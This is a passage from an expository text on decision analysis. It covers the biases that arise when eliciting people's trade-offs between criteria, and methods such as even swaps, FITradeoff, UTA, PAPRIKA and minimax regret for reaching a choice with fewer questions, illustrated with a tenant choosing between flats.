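The tenant can name the rent that makes up for twenty minutes, or the number of minutes that makes up for 250 euros. The two answers should give the same price for a minute. Philippe Delquié found in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993) that such answers differ systematically.

John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker had seen something similar with gambles. People gave conflicting answers when they named the sure amount that was as good as a gamble and when they named the probability that made the gamble as good as a sure amount. Hershey and Schoemaker attributed the conflict to framing, meaning whether people saw the outcomes as gains or as losses. Delquié extended their design to control for framing, but the bias remained, and it also appeared in plain trade-offs between two criteria. People give extra weight to the criterion in which they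 state their answer, an effect known as scale compatibility.

Suppose that whichever criterion the tenant answers in counts 1.3 times as much as it should:

| Question | Unbiased answer | Biased answer | Implied price of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rent makes 60 minutes as good as 40 minutes at 2,000 euros? | 1,750 euros | 1,808 euros | 9.62 euros |
| What commute at 2,000 euros is as good as 60 minutes at 1,750? | 40 minutes | 44.6 minutes | 16.25 euros |

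Neither question gives the true price of 12.50 euros. One gives that price divided by 1.3 and the other gives it multiplied by 1.3, so the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) is exactly 12.50 euros. This works only if the bias is equally strong on both criteria, which the analyst can't check from two answers. Still, an analyst who always leaves the rent blank gets every price too low and has no way of noticing.

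Delquié's own remedy, in *Bi-Matching* (1997), is to let people adjust two criteria at once until the options are equally good, so that neither criterion is the only one adjusted. *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* (2015) uses "bi-matching" differently, to mean putting a person's answer back into the question and asking them to adjust the other option. The two answers should describe the same indifference, but they differed consistently in one direction. The gap was wider for larger trade-offs and when both steps asked people to make an option worse. So the analyst should prefer "how much closer would the more expensive flat have to be?" to "how much farther away could the cheaper one be?"

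Rounding can swamp very small trade-offs, as it did with the cellar, even though the finding about size might favour them. Delquié (2003), in *Optimal Conflict in Preference Assessment*, describes how large trade-offs are harder and make answers less reliable, but also reveal more about preferences and make the unreliability matter less. For the tenant, trading about ten to twenty minutes against rent seems sensible.

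### Giving something up and getting it

Two questions that leave the same criterion blank can still get inconsistent answers, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion. Suppose the tenant lives 40 minutes from work for 2,000 euros, and the analyst asks what rent would persuade her to live 60 minutes away. Her answer puts a price on losing time. If she instead lived 60 minutes away for 1,750 euros, he could ask how much more she would pay to live 40 minutes away, and she would be pricing a gain. If a loss counts 1.2 times as much as an equal gain, she asks for 300 euros off in the first case and offers about 208 more in the second. Both answers are in euros, so scale compatibility can't explain the difference.

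Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto studied the two biases together in *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs* (2002), using medical decisions. They found significant evidence of both, but the biases varied in size from one trade-off to another, and most participants didn't consistently follow the pattern that either bias predicts. Loss aversion weakened as the durations in the questions grew longer.

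Because of this variation, estimating a person's bias once and dividing it out of all her later answers can introduce new errors. For example, a factor of 1.3 measured on rent and commuting may be wrong for rent and floor area. Bleichrodt and Pinto had themselves proposed numerical corrections of this sort with Peter Wakker in 2001, for choices under risk. Asking in both directions takes more questions but assumes less. The easiest precaution is to describe both flats as new offers, so that the tenant doesn't think of either as the one she would be leaving.

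### Weights that barely notice the range

When the range of a criterion shrinks, people adjust its weight too little. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported this in 1993, and Gregory Fischer found the same in his 1995 experiments. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) sums up the pattern by saying that people ignore the ranges if the weighting method doesn't stress them.

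Adjusting the weights only halfway can still distort a comparison. When the tenant rules out rents below 1,600 euros, her weights should move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24. On the original scale, she prefers the flat for 1,900 euros that is 20 minutes away to the flat of the same size for 1,600 euros that is 60 minutes away, by 6 points. If she moves her weights only half the required distance, to about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22, the two flats score the same.

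Printing the ranges next to the question may not help much. Pöyhönen and Raimo Hämäläinen tested this with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare criteria in pairs and state how much more important one is than the other. The weights did not clearly differ between questions that showed the ranges and questions that did not, although Pöyhönen attributes this partly to the design of the experiment. A matching question is a better safeguard, because people have to consider the forty minutes to say what rent makes up for them.

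### Points that only show the order

The range test was part of a larger experiment that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen ran over the internet. They compared five ways of finding weights: the Analytic Hierarchy Process, direct weighting, swing weighting, the trade-off procedure and SMART, in which people give the least important criterion 10 points and rate the others upwards from there. The five methods gave different weights, though in theory they should agree. Pöyhönen thinks the main reason is that people move away from their starting number in roughly even steps.

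In her example with four criteria, someone using SMART might give them 10, 20, 40 and 70 points. The same person using swing weighting, which starts from 100 at the top, might give them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but the heaviest criterion gets a weight of 0.50 under SMART and 0.29 under swing weighting.

Verbal answers are no more reliable. "Strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, but 2.33 on an alternative scale that the researchers also tried. People picked the phrase about equally often on both scales, in 22% and 18% of judgments, so the ratio came mostly from the scale.

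Evenly spaced points can also explain why a criterion often gains weight when the analyst splits it in two. Suppose the tenant rates rent, commuting and floor area at 100, 90 and 80, which gives floor area 30% of the total. If the analyst splits floor area into living room and bedroom, and the tenant continues in steps of ten with 100, 90, 80 and 70, the two rooms together get 44%. Early studies found this splitting bias in averages over large groups. Pöyhönen found that averages hide what individuals do, and that splitting a criterion can lower its weight as well as raise it.

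Trade-off questions avoid this fault because they don't ask for points, but they have other reliability problems. *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* says that the trade-off procedure has a strong theoretical foundation but that experiments have found inconsistencies in its results. It relies on a 1993 review by Weber and Katrin Borcherding. Later papers often repeat that 67% of results were inconsistent, and attribute the figure to the study of nuclear waste sites by Borcherding, Thomas Eppel and Detlof von Winterfeldt.

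A rate like that means little without the cut-off that separates consistent answers from inconsistent ones. Suppose three answers link three criteria in a loop, as when the analyst asked the tenant one more question than he needed, and each answer gives a ratio of weights with a random error of about 10%. If any mismatch above 10% counts as inconsistent, 56% of people fail. With the same answers, 25% fail at a cut-off of 20%, and 8% fail at 30%. The 67% is not the chance that a single answer is wrong, and it shouldn't be used to rank the trade-off procedure against methods that have no consistency check.

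Pöyhönen concludes that no weighting method is superior and that the analyst should go through the results with the decision maker as the weights emerge. In one of her experiments, people who had learned more about the method showed less bias, though the groups were small and she calls the result preliminary. She says published applications never mention these problems because nobody checks for them in practice.

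### Starting points pull the answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen. In an experiment that Sun and colleagues cite, people guessed that the Mississippi is about 700 miles long on average after hearing that it is more than 200 miles long, and about 10,000 after hearing that it is less than 20,000.

In midvalue splitting, the analyst introduces an anchor whenever he proposes a level himself. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation* with 320 people from six European countries, who judged apartments on rent (700 to 1,500 euros) and commuting distance (5 to 20 kilometres). One group first considered two low levels as possible midvalues, and another considered two high ones. Two groups saw one low and one high level, as counter-anchors, and the last group saw none. Everyone then named a midvalue.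 The table gives the midvalues as a share of the range, measured from the lowest level.

| Group | Rents shown first | Rent midvalue | Distance midvalue | Score of a test flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 860, then 1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| No anchor | none | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 860, then 1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 1,340, then 860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
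| High anchor | 1,340, then 1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The rent midvalue differed by 0.59 standard deviations between the low and high groups, and the distance midvalue by 0.42, which are medium-sized effects. A shift of 7% of the tenant's rent range would be 70 euros, which is worth 5.6 points at rents above 1,600 euros. That is more than the 5-point difference between flats Q and R.

The counter-anchors helped on rent, in the sense that both groups given them landed between the extremes. The group without an anchor did too, and the three remedies did not differ significantly from one another. On distance, the differences among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the counter-anchor groups ended up level with the low-anchor group or just below it.

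The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that the remedies removed the bias. Before the midvalue questions, each participant had adjusted a test flat until it was as good as two others, and the experiment fixed the score of those two at 0.5. Consistent answers would therefore give the test flat a score of 0.5 too. All five groups gave it a score significantly above 0.5, and the low-anchor group came closest. Some other error seems to have raised every group's score, and the low anchor may have happened to offset part of it. The remedies counteracted a high starting point, but the experiment does not show that they lead to the right curve.

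The consistency check built into midvalue splitting gives little protection against anchoring, because three points shifted together by the anchor still agree with one another. The researchers also dropped 84 people, about a fifth of those who finished, for giving levels outside the range or the same level three times. Many people evidently find the task hard without an analyst present.

In the trade-off procedure, the suspected anchor, the worst level of the criterion being adjusted, is less visible. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which drew on the same questionnaire, found that the middle criterion gets more weight when the reference is the lightest criterion instead of the heaviest. The other two lose weight, with the heaviest falling from 0.59 to 0.55 and the lightest from 0.14 to 0.12. To see whether this mattered, the researchers used each person's two sets of weights to rank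 sets of five simulated apartments. The two rankings ordered about 15% of the pairs of apartments differently.

Anchoring may not be the only cause, because random error shifts the averages in the same direction. Suppose the true weights are in the proportions 1 to 0.5 to 0.2, which gives the middle criterion a weight of 0.29. People compare the heaviest and lightest criteria correctly, but their answer about the middle one is off by a fifth of the value range, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. The middle criterion's weight then averages 0.28 with the heaviest criterion as the reference and 0.34 with the lightest. This gap is about 0.05, compared with the observed 0.06. It occurs because the second calculation divides by the answer, so an answer that is too small raises the weight more than one that is too large lowers it. Errors of this size are large but possible in an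 online survey.

The best-worst variant, which uses both references, gave weights of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. Sun and colleagues take these intermediate values as a sign that the variant reduces the bias. But a method that fits weights to both sets of answers will nearly always give values between those from each set alone, whether or not the true weights lie there. The variant helps instead by exposing the conflict between the two sets, so that the analyst can ask about it.

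Warning people about anchoring, or paying them for accuracy, has often had only limited effects. Changing the task has worked more consistently. The simplest change is for the analyst not to suggest a number, which adds no work. For standard sequences, Sun and colleagues suggest working through the range once from each end and averaging the two curves, although they have not tested this.

### Biases that add up along the way

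A bias in one answer may be too small to matter, but a procedure that repeats it at every step can lead to the wrong choice. In *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) look for sequences of questions in which the biases cancel out, so that the decision maker doesn't have to change how she answers. They test the idea on even swaps, a procedure that makes options equal on one criterion at a time by adjusting another criterion to compensate.

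A single swap can reverse the tenant's preference between two flats. Q costs 1,000 euros and is 60 minutes from work, while R costs 1,750 euros and is 30 minutes away. Both have 60 square metres, and she prefers Q by 62 points to 57. To compare them on commuting alone, the analyst asks what commute would make up for raising Q's rent to 1,750 euros. The higher rent lowers Q's score by 30 points, so she should say 20 minutes. But because she is answering in minutes, she may give them too much weight. If she overweights them by a factor of 1.3, she will accept a commute of about 34 minutes. That is longer than R's 30 minutes, so the comparison favours R even though she prefers Q. With more criteria, each swap into minutes would favour the flat that was originally closer to work.

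Lahtinen and colleagues propose four countermeasures:

- *An auxiliary measuring stick.* The analyst expresses every difference in terms of a criterion on which all the options are equal. If each flat came with the same one-off moving grant, he could convert both rent and commuting into changes in the grant. Q's advantage on rent would shrink from 30 points to 23 and R's advantage on commuting from 25 to 19, and Q would stay ahead.
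- *A virtual reference option.* Instead of treating one real flat as the starting point, the analyst invents one in the middle. Each real flat then brings some gains and some losses, so loss aversion is less likely to favour one of them throughout.
- *Rotating the reference point.* Different options take turns as the starting point.
- *Restarting partway.* Once the weakest options are out, the analyst goes back to the original descriptions of the rest, which discards the bias that has built up. In swing weighting he also narrows the ranges and asks for new weights.

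In an earlier presentation of this work, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, report simulations with artificial decision makers. These overweighted the measuring stick by a factor of 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 and losses by 1, 1.2 or 1.4, and in half of the settings they also made random errors. The problems had three, five or eight criteria and two, five or eight options, with 5,000 random sets of options for each combination. The percentages show how often each method ended with the same option as an unbiased process:

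| Method | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary even swaps, with a real option as the reference | 86% |
| Virtual reference option | 92% |
| Virtual reference and auxiliary measuring stick | 94% |
| Auxiliary stick, rotating reference and restarts, two options at a time | 93% |
| Auxiliary stick, virtual reference and restarts, two options at a time | 98% |

The last method needs about twice as many swaps as the others. Without random errors, it always found the correct option. The advantage of all four methods over ordinary even swaps grew with the number of criteria.

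These results come from decision makers who have exactly the biases that the techniques are meant to cancel, and whose biases stay constant in strength. Bleichrodt and Pinto's participants were less regular, so the gains with real people are likely to be smaller. The auxiliary measuring stick still looks worth adopting, because it works without the analyst knowing how large the bias is. But it requires evening out every real criterion, so comparing Q and R takes two swaps instead of one. It also requires a criterion that the decision maker can easily trade against all the others, which may be hard to find.

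### Is there a preference to find?

Theorists disagree about whether there is a true preference for these remedies to recover. In classical theory, the tenant has a definite rate of exchange between minutes and euros, and a question reveals it with some error. Tversky argued that people instead construct their preferences during questioning. His main evidence was that methods that ought to be equivalent produce systematically different answers.

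People's answers can be consistent with each other and still depend on an arbitrary starting point. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues (2003), an arbitrary number changed how people valued things such as a bottle of wine or listening to an unpleasant noise, and their later choices agreed with those first values. This is called "coherent arbitrariness". A respondent could therefore pass every consistency check even if her trade-off rate came from the first number the analyst mentioned.

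Biased answers don't prove that people have no underlying values. Huber, Ariely and Fischer gave people someone else's values and asked them to apply these by choosing, rating and matching. The correct answers were known, so any consistent bias had to come from expressing the preference. Even people who know exactly what they are supposed to want can misstate it. The experiment can't show that the tenant has such well-defined values, because it tested only people who had been given theirs.

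An analyst could partly separate the two views by asking in opposite directions on different days. If the tenant has a stable price for a minute, her two answers should lie on either side of it, and their midpoint should stay about the same. If she is making up the price during the questioning, the midpoint will shift depending on which question came first.

My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it picked one view for everything.

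The order of the tenant's criteria is probably stable. In the 2026 experiment, 85% of participants put rent first, and people's points seem to mostly reflect the order of their criteria. Her exact price for a minute, which she may never have had to name before, is more likely to form during the interview.

If a respondent has a stable preference and two of her answers differ only through error, the analyst can average them. If she is still forming the preference, the average may be a figure she would never endorse, so he should show her the conflict and let her settle it. Showing her the conflict is safer when the trade-off could change the decision, because it also works if her preference was already stable. To limit the influence of context, Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, propose showing people the levels of the criteria before the questions begin.

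### Signs of trouble and what to ask next

The analyst needs to follow up only where a different answer could change which flat comes first.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| A minute costs more when she answers in minutes than when she answers in euros | Scale compatibility | Let her adjust rent and commute together, starting between her two answers |
| She wants far more for giving up a short commute than she would pay to get one | Loss aversion | Repeat the question with two flats that are both new to her |
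| Her answers stay close to the first level she heard | Anchoring | Return to the question later, from the other end of the range and without suggesting a level |
| She keeps the same weights after the rent range has halved | Judging importance in general | Ask for a match across the whole of the new range |
| Her points are evenly spaced, or all her rents are multiples of 100 | Ranking or rounding | Use a larger trade-off, or offer choices on either side of her answer |
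| She firmly prefers the cheaper of two flats that she has just matched | Prominence effect | Raise its rent in steps until she switches, then show her both prices |
| She names levels outside the range, or the same level every time | Misunderstanding | Try a pair in which one flat is better on everything, then explain the task again |

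## Reaching a decision with fewer questions

An analyst who follows up only the answers that could change the decision can also choose the initial questions by that rule. The tenant is choosing between flats P, Q and R, which score 71, 62 and 57 points under her full value function. The analyst can identify P as the best flat with far less information than the full function requires.

Flat P costs 1,300 euros, is 50 minutes from work and has 80 square metres. Flat Q costs 1,000 euros, is 60 minutes from work and has 60 square metres. The tenant has said that a flat for 1,600 euros, 42 minutes away, is as good as one for 1,000 euros, 60 minutes away. Saving 600 euros from a price of 1,600 is therefore worth 18 minutes to her, and the 300 euros she would save by taking Q are worth 9. P is 10 minutes closer, so she should prefer it even if she puts no value on the extra 20 square metres.

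R costs 1,750 euros, is 30 minutes away and has 60 square metres. To compare it with P, the analyst needs a second answer, that 250 euros above 1,600 are worth the twenty minutes between 60 and 40. P is 450 euros cheaper than R, with 150 of those euros above 1,600, worth 12 minutes, and 300 below, worth 9. P's lower price is therefore worth 21 minutes. R is twenty minutes closer, but ten of those minutes lie below 40, where the analyst has no answer. If he assumes that later minutes saved are worth no more than earlier ones, R's advantage is worth at most 20 minutes, and P is again the better choice.

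Two answers were enough to settle the choice, though a full description would take five. This depends on the assumption about later minutes, which is false for person B, who wants to cycle to work and values the later minutes twice as much as the earlier ones.

Asking "P or Q?" and then "P or R?" would also have taken two questions. Finding the best of m options takes only m − 1 direct choices, however complicated the preferences are. The advantage of matching is that each question changes just two criteria, while P and Q differ on three. With ten criteria, a direct choice can be very hard.

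The analyst can also take a middle course between the two by shrinking P to 60 square metres and asking the tenant to choose between this smaller flat and Q, then between it and R. If she prefers the smaller flat both times, she must prefer the real P too, and the analyst needs neither the break points nor the assumption about later minutes. But without the extra space, P beats Q by only one point, or about 33 euros of rent, so she may well get that choice wrong.

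### Even swaps

In *Even Swaps* (1998), John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa presented a method for reaching a decision with fewer questions. Each swap is a matching question about a real option. The decision maker uses swaps to make the options equal on one criterion after another, until one option is at least as good as the others on every criterion.

Their example is the consultant who wants to rent an office, which Bouyssou and Pirlot also use. He has five to choose from:

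| | Parkway | Lombard | Baranov | Montana | Pierpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 45 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Clients nearby (%) | 50 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Services | A | B | C | A | C |
| Size (square feet) | 800 | 700 | 500 | 950 | 700 |
| Monthly cost (dollars) | 1,850 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 1,750 |

Two offices drop out before any swap. Lombard is at least as good as Pierpoint on every criterion, so it dominates Pierpoint. Montana costs 50 dollars more than Parkway but is better or equal on everything else, and the consultant is happy to treat that as dominance too. Four swaps settle the rest:

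1. Baranov's commute rises from 20 to 25 minutes, and its share of nearby clients rises from 70% to 78% to make up for it. All three offices now have the same commute.
2. Baranov's services improve from C to B, and its cost rises from 1,500 to 1,750 dollars.
3. Montana's services fall from A to B, and its cost falls from 1,900 to 1,800 dollars. All three offices now have services of grade B, and Lombard dominates Baranov.
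4. Lombard grows from 700 to 950 square feet, and its cost rises from 1,700 to 1,950 dollars. Montana now has more clients nearby and costs less, so the consultant takes Montana.

An additive value function with one bend on each of the four continuous criteria would have taken nine answers. The swaps don't require additivity, as long as the consultant thinks about the whole office each time. But biases can build up from one swap to the next, as Lahtinen and colleagues found.

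The answers are of little use when another office comes on the market. Say it is 35 minutes away, with 90% of clients nearby, grade B services and 800 square feet, for 1,700 dollars. To compare it with Montana, the consultant can reuse his third swap, which expresses Montana as a grade B office for 1,800 dollars. But he has never put a price on ten more minutes, 150 square feet at this size, or the step from 85% to 90% of clients. Each swap gives the price of one particular change, so he has no curve from which to read off other prices.

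### Software that proposes the swaps

In small problems, dominance eliminates many of the options. When criteria are unrelated, however, the chance that one given option beats another on all of them halves with each criterion added, and is about 3% with five. Larger problems therefore need more swaps, and the decision maker has to find good ones.

*Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* (Bhattacharjya and Kephart, 2014) describes a program that chooses the questions. The program is given the value curve for each criterion and starts with a probability distribution over the weights, which can treat all weights as equally likely. It then calculates the probability that the decision maker prefers one option to another. When that probability reaches a threshold for some pair (90% in the paper's tests), the program asks her to confirm the preference.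 If she does, it removes the less preferred option, and if she doesn't, it rules out every set of weights under which she would have said yes.

If no pair reaches the threshold, the program proposes a swap. It takes the pair in which one option is most likely to be better, and picks two criteria so that the swap will probably remove one of that option's remaining disadvantages. The program uses the decision maker's answer to narrow the distribution of weights, allowing for some error. If she says that no level could make up for the change, the program reverses the swap. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that the reverse swap must be possible in that case.

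They tested the program on simulated decision makers with straight-line value curves, using 100 random problems of each size. Learning from the answers reduced the average number of steps in the larger problems:

| Criteria | Options | Steps without learning | Steps with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.4 | 11.5 |

With eight options, learning reduced the number of steps by 18% and 20%. With only two, it helped little because there were few questions left to ask. The program does some of the steps alone, such as deleting a dominated option, so the percentage reduction in questions could be larger or smaller. In the larger problems, learning also made the questions easier on average by shifting the balance from swaps to yes-or-no confirmations. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real people. The simulated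 people always confirmed or rejected a preference correctly, and the counts leave out the questions needed to find the curves.

### The functions that remain possible

These shortcuts rely on a set of possible value functions that shrinks with each answer. Before the first question, any six positive slopes could be the tenant's. Each match then adds an equation, and each choice adds an inequality. An assumption such as "later minutes are worth no more than earlier ones" also adds an inequality, but it comes from the analyst instead of the tenant. Because all these conditions are linear in the slopes, the remaining functions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

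Linear programming can find the smallest lead that P has over R anywhere in that region. In terms of the slopes, the lead is

v(P) − v(R) = 150·r₁ + 300·r₂ − 10·c₁ − 10·c₂ + 20·a₂.

Let c₁ = 1, which sets the unit. The two answers give r₁ = 0.08 and r₂ = 0.03, so P's lead over R becomes 11 − 10·c₂ + 20·a₂. This lead is smallest when c₂ is 1, the largest value the assumption allows, and a₂ is 0. P then leads by one point, so it beats R under every remaining function. With the first answer alone, r₁ could be almost 0 and P could trail by nearly 11 points, so the analyst needed the second answer.

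The questioning ends once one option beats every other under all the weights that fit the answers so far. Until then, options that can't be best under any of those weights can be discarded. Comparing options in pairs doesn't find all of these. For example, suppose one option has a value of 0.4 on each of two criteria, and two rivals each have 1 on a different criterion and 0 on the other. The first option beats each rival under some weights, but its total is always 0.4, and one of the rivals always totals at least 0.5. To catch such cases, the program searches for a single set of weights under which the option is at least as good as every other option. If there is none, the option can be discarded.

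### Choices in place of matches

FITradeoff ("flexible and interactive tradeoff") combines this test with the trade-off procedure for finding weights. *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* introduced it in 2016. The method works towards exact weights but stops as soon as one option remains or the decision maker can't give any more information. She never has to name a matching level.

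For the flats, the analyst first finds the three value curves and has the tenant rank the ranges, with rent first, commuting second and floor area third. Any of the three flats could still be best: Q if she cares almost only about rent, R if rent and commuting matter equally and area hardly at all, and P if all three weights are equal.

He now offers her a choice at the middle of the rent curve, whereas in the trade-off procedure he would ask what rent makes up for the whole commuting range. She can pay 2,000 euros and live 20 minutes from work, or pay 1,687.50 euros and live 60 minutes away, with 40 square metres either way. She takes the shorter commute, so commuting has more than half the weight of rent. He then compares the next two criteria in the ranking. For 2,000 euros, she can have 80 square metres 60 minutes from work, or 40 square metres 45 minutes away. She takes the larger flat,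 so floor area has more than half the weight of commuting.

| What the analyst knows | Possible weight of rent | Flats that could be best |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking | 0.33 to 1 | P, Q, R |
| The ranking and the first choice | 0.33 to 0.67 | P, Q, R |
| The ranking and both choices | 0.33 to 0.57 | P |

The weights are still very imprecise, but P is the best flat under all the weights still possible. If more than one flat had remained, he would have returned to rent and commuting and offered her a choice at the middle of the remaining range. She can also decline to answer a question, and he then asks a different one. If she stops early, he gives her the list of flats that could still be best.

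de Almeida-Filho, de Almeida and Costa (2017), in *A flexible elicitation procedure for additive model scale constants*, report how many answers this takes. Students on a postgraduate course for professionals applied the method to 23 real decisions from their organisations, such as choosing a supplier, with three to eight criteria and three to 27 options. They needed 4.7 answers on average after ranking the weights, and the median was three. The most common number was zero, because the ranking alone had settled the matter. One decision took 32 answers, probably because the options were so close. Without it, the average would have been about 3.5.

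The minimum for exact weights is n − 1 matches, which for these decisions averages 3.0 and also has a median of three. FITradeoff therefore replaced matches with choices without reducing the number of answers below that minimum. De Almeida-Filho and colleagues also compare it with a fuller version of the trade-off procedure, in which two choices bracket each match. That version would take 9.1 answers on average, and the difference from FITradeoff was statistically significant. But they calculated both benchmarks from the number of criteria, and nobody went through the same decision both ways. The method is based on the premise that choices are easier and more reliable than matches, which the study did not test.

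### Starting from whole options

Sometimes the decision maker can already rank a few options as wholes. The tenant, for example, may have visited several flats and be quite sure of her order. UTA (from the French for "additive utilities"), which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos developed around 1980, infers the value functions from such a ranking.

The analyst fixes the break points and treats the slopes as unknown. For each option x that she ranks above another option y, he writes

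v(x) − v(y) + e ≥ ε,

where ε is a small positive number and e is an error term that can't be negative. Linear programming finds the slopes that make the sum of the errors as small as possible. If the sum is zero, the function reproduces her whole ranking. If it isn't, the analyst still gets a function, together with a measure of how badly it fits.

Usually many functions fit equally well, and some are odd, with all the weight on one criterion. A common variant of UTA finds several extreme functions and averages them. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando, in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, take the best-fitting function whose smallest slope is as large as possible, which keeps every criterion in the function unless the answers require dropping one. Both rules are conventions for choosing a function when the decision maker has not said enough to determine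 one, and nothing she said supports either rule.

Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński proposed in 2008, keeps every value function that fits the answers instead of choosing one. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if all of these functions give it at least as high a value, and "possibly" preferred if at least one does.

If the tenant has ranked P above Q and Q above R, then she necessarily prefers a flat for 1,500 euros, 50 minutes away, with 80 square metres to one for 1,200 euros, 60 minutes away, with 60 square metres. These two flats differ exactly as P and Q do, within the same intervals. But a flat for 1,600 euros, 40 minutes away, with 60 square metres could rank above or below P, because her ranking doesn't determine how much she would pay for space. The method reports this comparison as undetermined, whereas UTA would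 give each flat a score.

Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler devised PAPRIKA ("potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives") to rank every possible option. It uses a few fixed levels on each criterion and asks the decision maker to rank pairs of invented options that differ on only two criteria. After each answer, the software removes every pair whose order follows from her answers so far.

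The tenant's table has three levels per criterion, which gives 27 possible flats and 351 pairs. In 189 of these pairs, one flat dominates the other. Of the remaining 162, 81 differ on exactly two criteria. The level they share on the third criterion makes no difference, so these 81 pairs reduce to 27 distinct questions. She won't have to answer them all. For example, if she would rather cut the rent from 2,000 to 1,600 euros than the commute from 60 to 40 minutes, and would rather have that shorter commute than go from 40 to 60 square metres, then she must prefer the rent cut to the extra space.

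The saving grows with the size of the problem. Eight criteria with four levels each give 65,536 possible options and more than two billion pairs, but about 95 answers are enough to rank nearly all of them. Five criteria with three levels each take about 25 answers. In simulations, stopping after the pairs that differ on two criteria gave a ranking very close to the complete one.

This is less remarkable than the huge number of pairs makes it look, because the two models have only 23 and nine unknowns by the count for a complete elicitation. PAPRIKA therefore takes about four choices per unknown in the larger model and three in the smaller. Placing each unknown within 1/64 of its range would take six. PAPRIKA takes fewer because the aim is to get the order of the options right, and many different point values give the same order.

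### Choosing the next question

Several of these methods leave open which question to ask next. A good rule depends on what the analyst wants to find out.

An analyst who only wants to recommend a flat can use minimax regret, the rule that Braziunas and Boutilier apply to generalized additive models. A flat's maximum regret is the most that the tenant could lose by taking it instead of another, under any value function still possible. The analyst provisionally recommends the flat with the lowest maximum regret, then looks for a question that will reduce it.

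After the tenant has ranked the weights, the maximum regret is 18 points for P, just over 18 for Q and 60 for R. Suppose the analyst is considering the two choices from the FITradeoff example. If he asks about rent and commuting first, the lowest maximum regret will be at most about 9 points, whichever way she answers. If he starts with commuting and floor area, it could stay at 18. So he asks about rent and commuting, and when she takes the shorter commute, P's maximum regret falls to 4 points. He could reasonably stop there and recommend P, because even if Q or R is actually better, she would lose at most 4 points.

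Market research aims to learn the customer's preferences, with no immediate decision to make, and a common approach is to cut the set of possible functions in half. Olivier Toubia and colleagues published this polyhedral method in 2003 and 2004. Their program treats the set as a polyhedron and finds a central point and the longest direction, along which the preferences are most uncertain. It then looks for two products between which the customer's choice will cut the polyhedron through the centre, roughly across that direction.

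This works well in practice, but successive cuts can be almost parallel, and nobody had proved that the set always shrinks to a single function. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) gives a version with a proof. The method finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron, then asks one question for each unknown, constructed so that the cuts pass through the centre of the ball at right angles to one another. With m unknowns, each round of m choices multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √(1 − 1/m).

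The guarantee is weak, because with five unknowns a round of five choices is certain to reduce the radius by only about 11%. At that rate, narrowing the uncertainty to 1/64 of its original width could take 190 choices, whereas repeatedly halving five separate ranges takes 30. The actual reduction is usually much faster. In a test with a long, thin starting set, the older method's first four cuts were nearly parallel and the new method shrank the set more evenly, but the two differed little after twelve questions. For a curved utility function on a single criterion, one measure of worst-case error fell below 0.1 after 54 questions with one set of starting break points and after 80 with another.

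The proof assumes that the decision maker never makes a mistake. It also covers only several criteria with straight-line values or one criterion with a curve, whereas the tenant has three criteria with curves. Treating her six slopes as six separate weights doesn't fully solve this, because the method may require a comparison between two flats where one is better on the upper rent interval and worse on the lower one, and no two rents differ in that way. For a single curved criterion, the method avoids this problem by using questions about gambles.

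Halving can also waste questions when the goal is to make a decision. P, Q and R all have at least 60 square metres, so the value of space between 40 and 60 can't affect the choice between them. A rule for shrinking the whole set will still produce questions about it.

Finding the best sequence of questions is impractical for all but small problems, because the number of possible sequences can grow as fast as a factorial. *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017) therefore presents quick rules for choosing the next question when an analyst wants a full ranking. Some rules use the preferences that are already necessary, or each option's highest and lowest possible ranks. Others use the share of possible value functions under which one option beats another, or under which an option takes a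 given rank. Some of the rules did well across a variety of simulated problems, and an experiment in which 101 people answered questions to rank ten mobile phone packages on four criteria supported this result.

### What stopping early gives up

The analyst who stopped after two answers can't say much about the next flat. Suppose it costs 1,600 euros, is 40 minutes away and has 60 square metres. He can work out that P's lead over it is 20·a₂ − 1, but he doesn't know a₂, the value of a square metre above 60. One more easy question is enough, because P is better if the tenant would give up more than a minute of commuting for twenty extra square metres. If he had asked all five questions at the start, he wouldn't need this one. Stopping early makes sense for a single choice from a fixed list, but if the tenant expects to look at new flats every week, he will soon have to ask the three questions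 he skipped.

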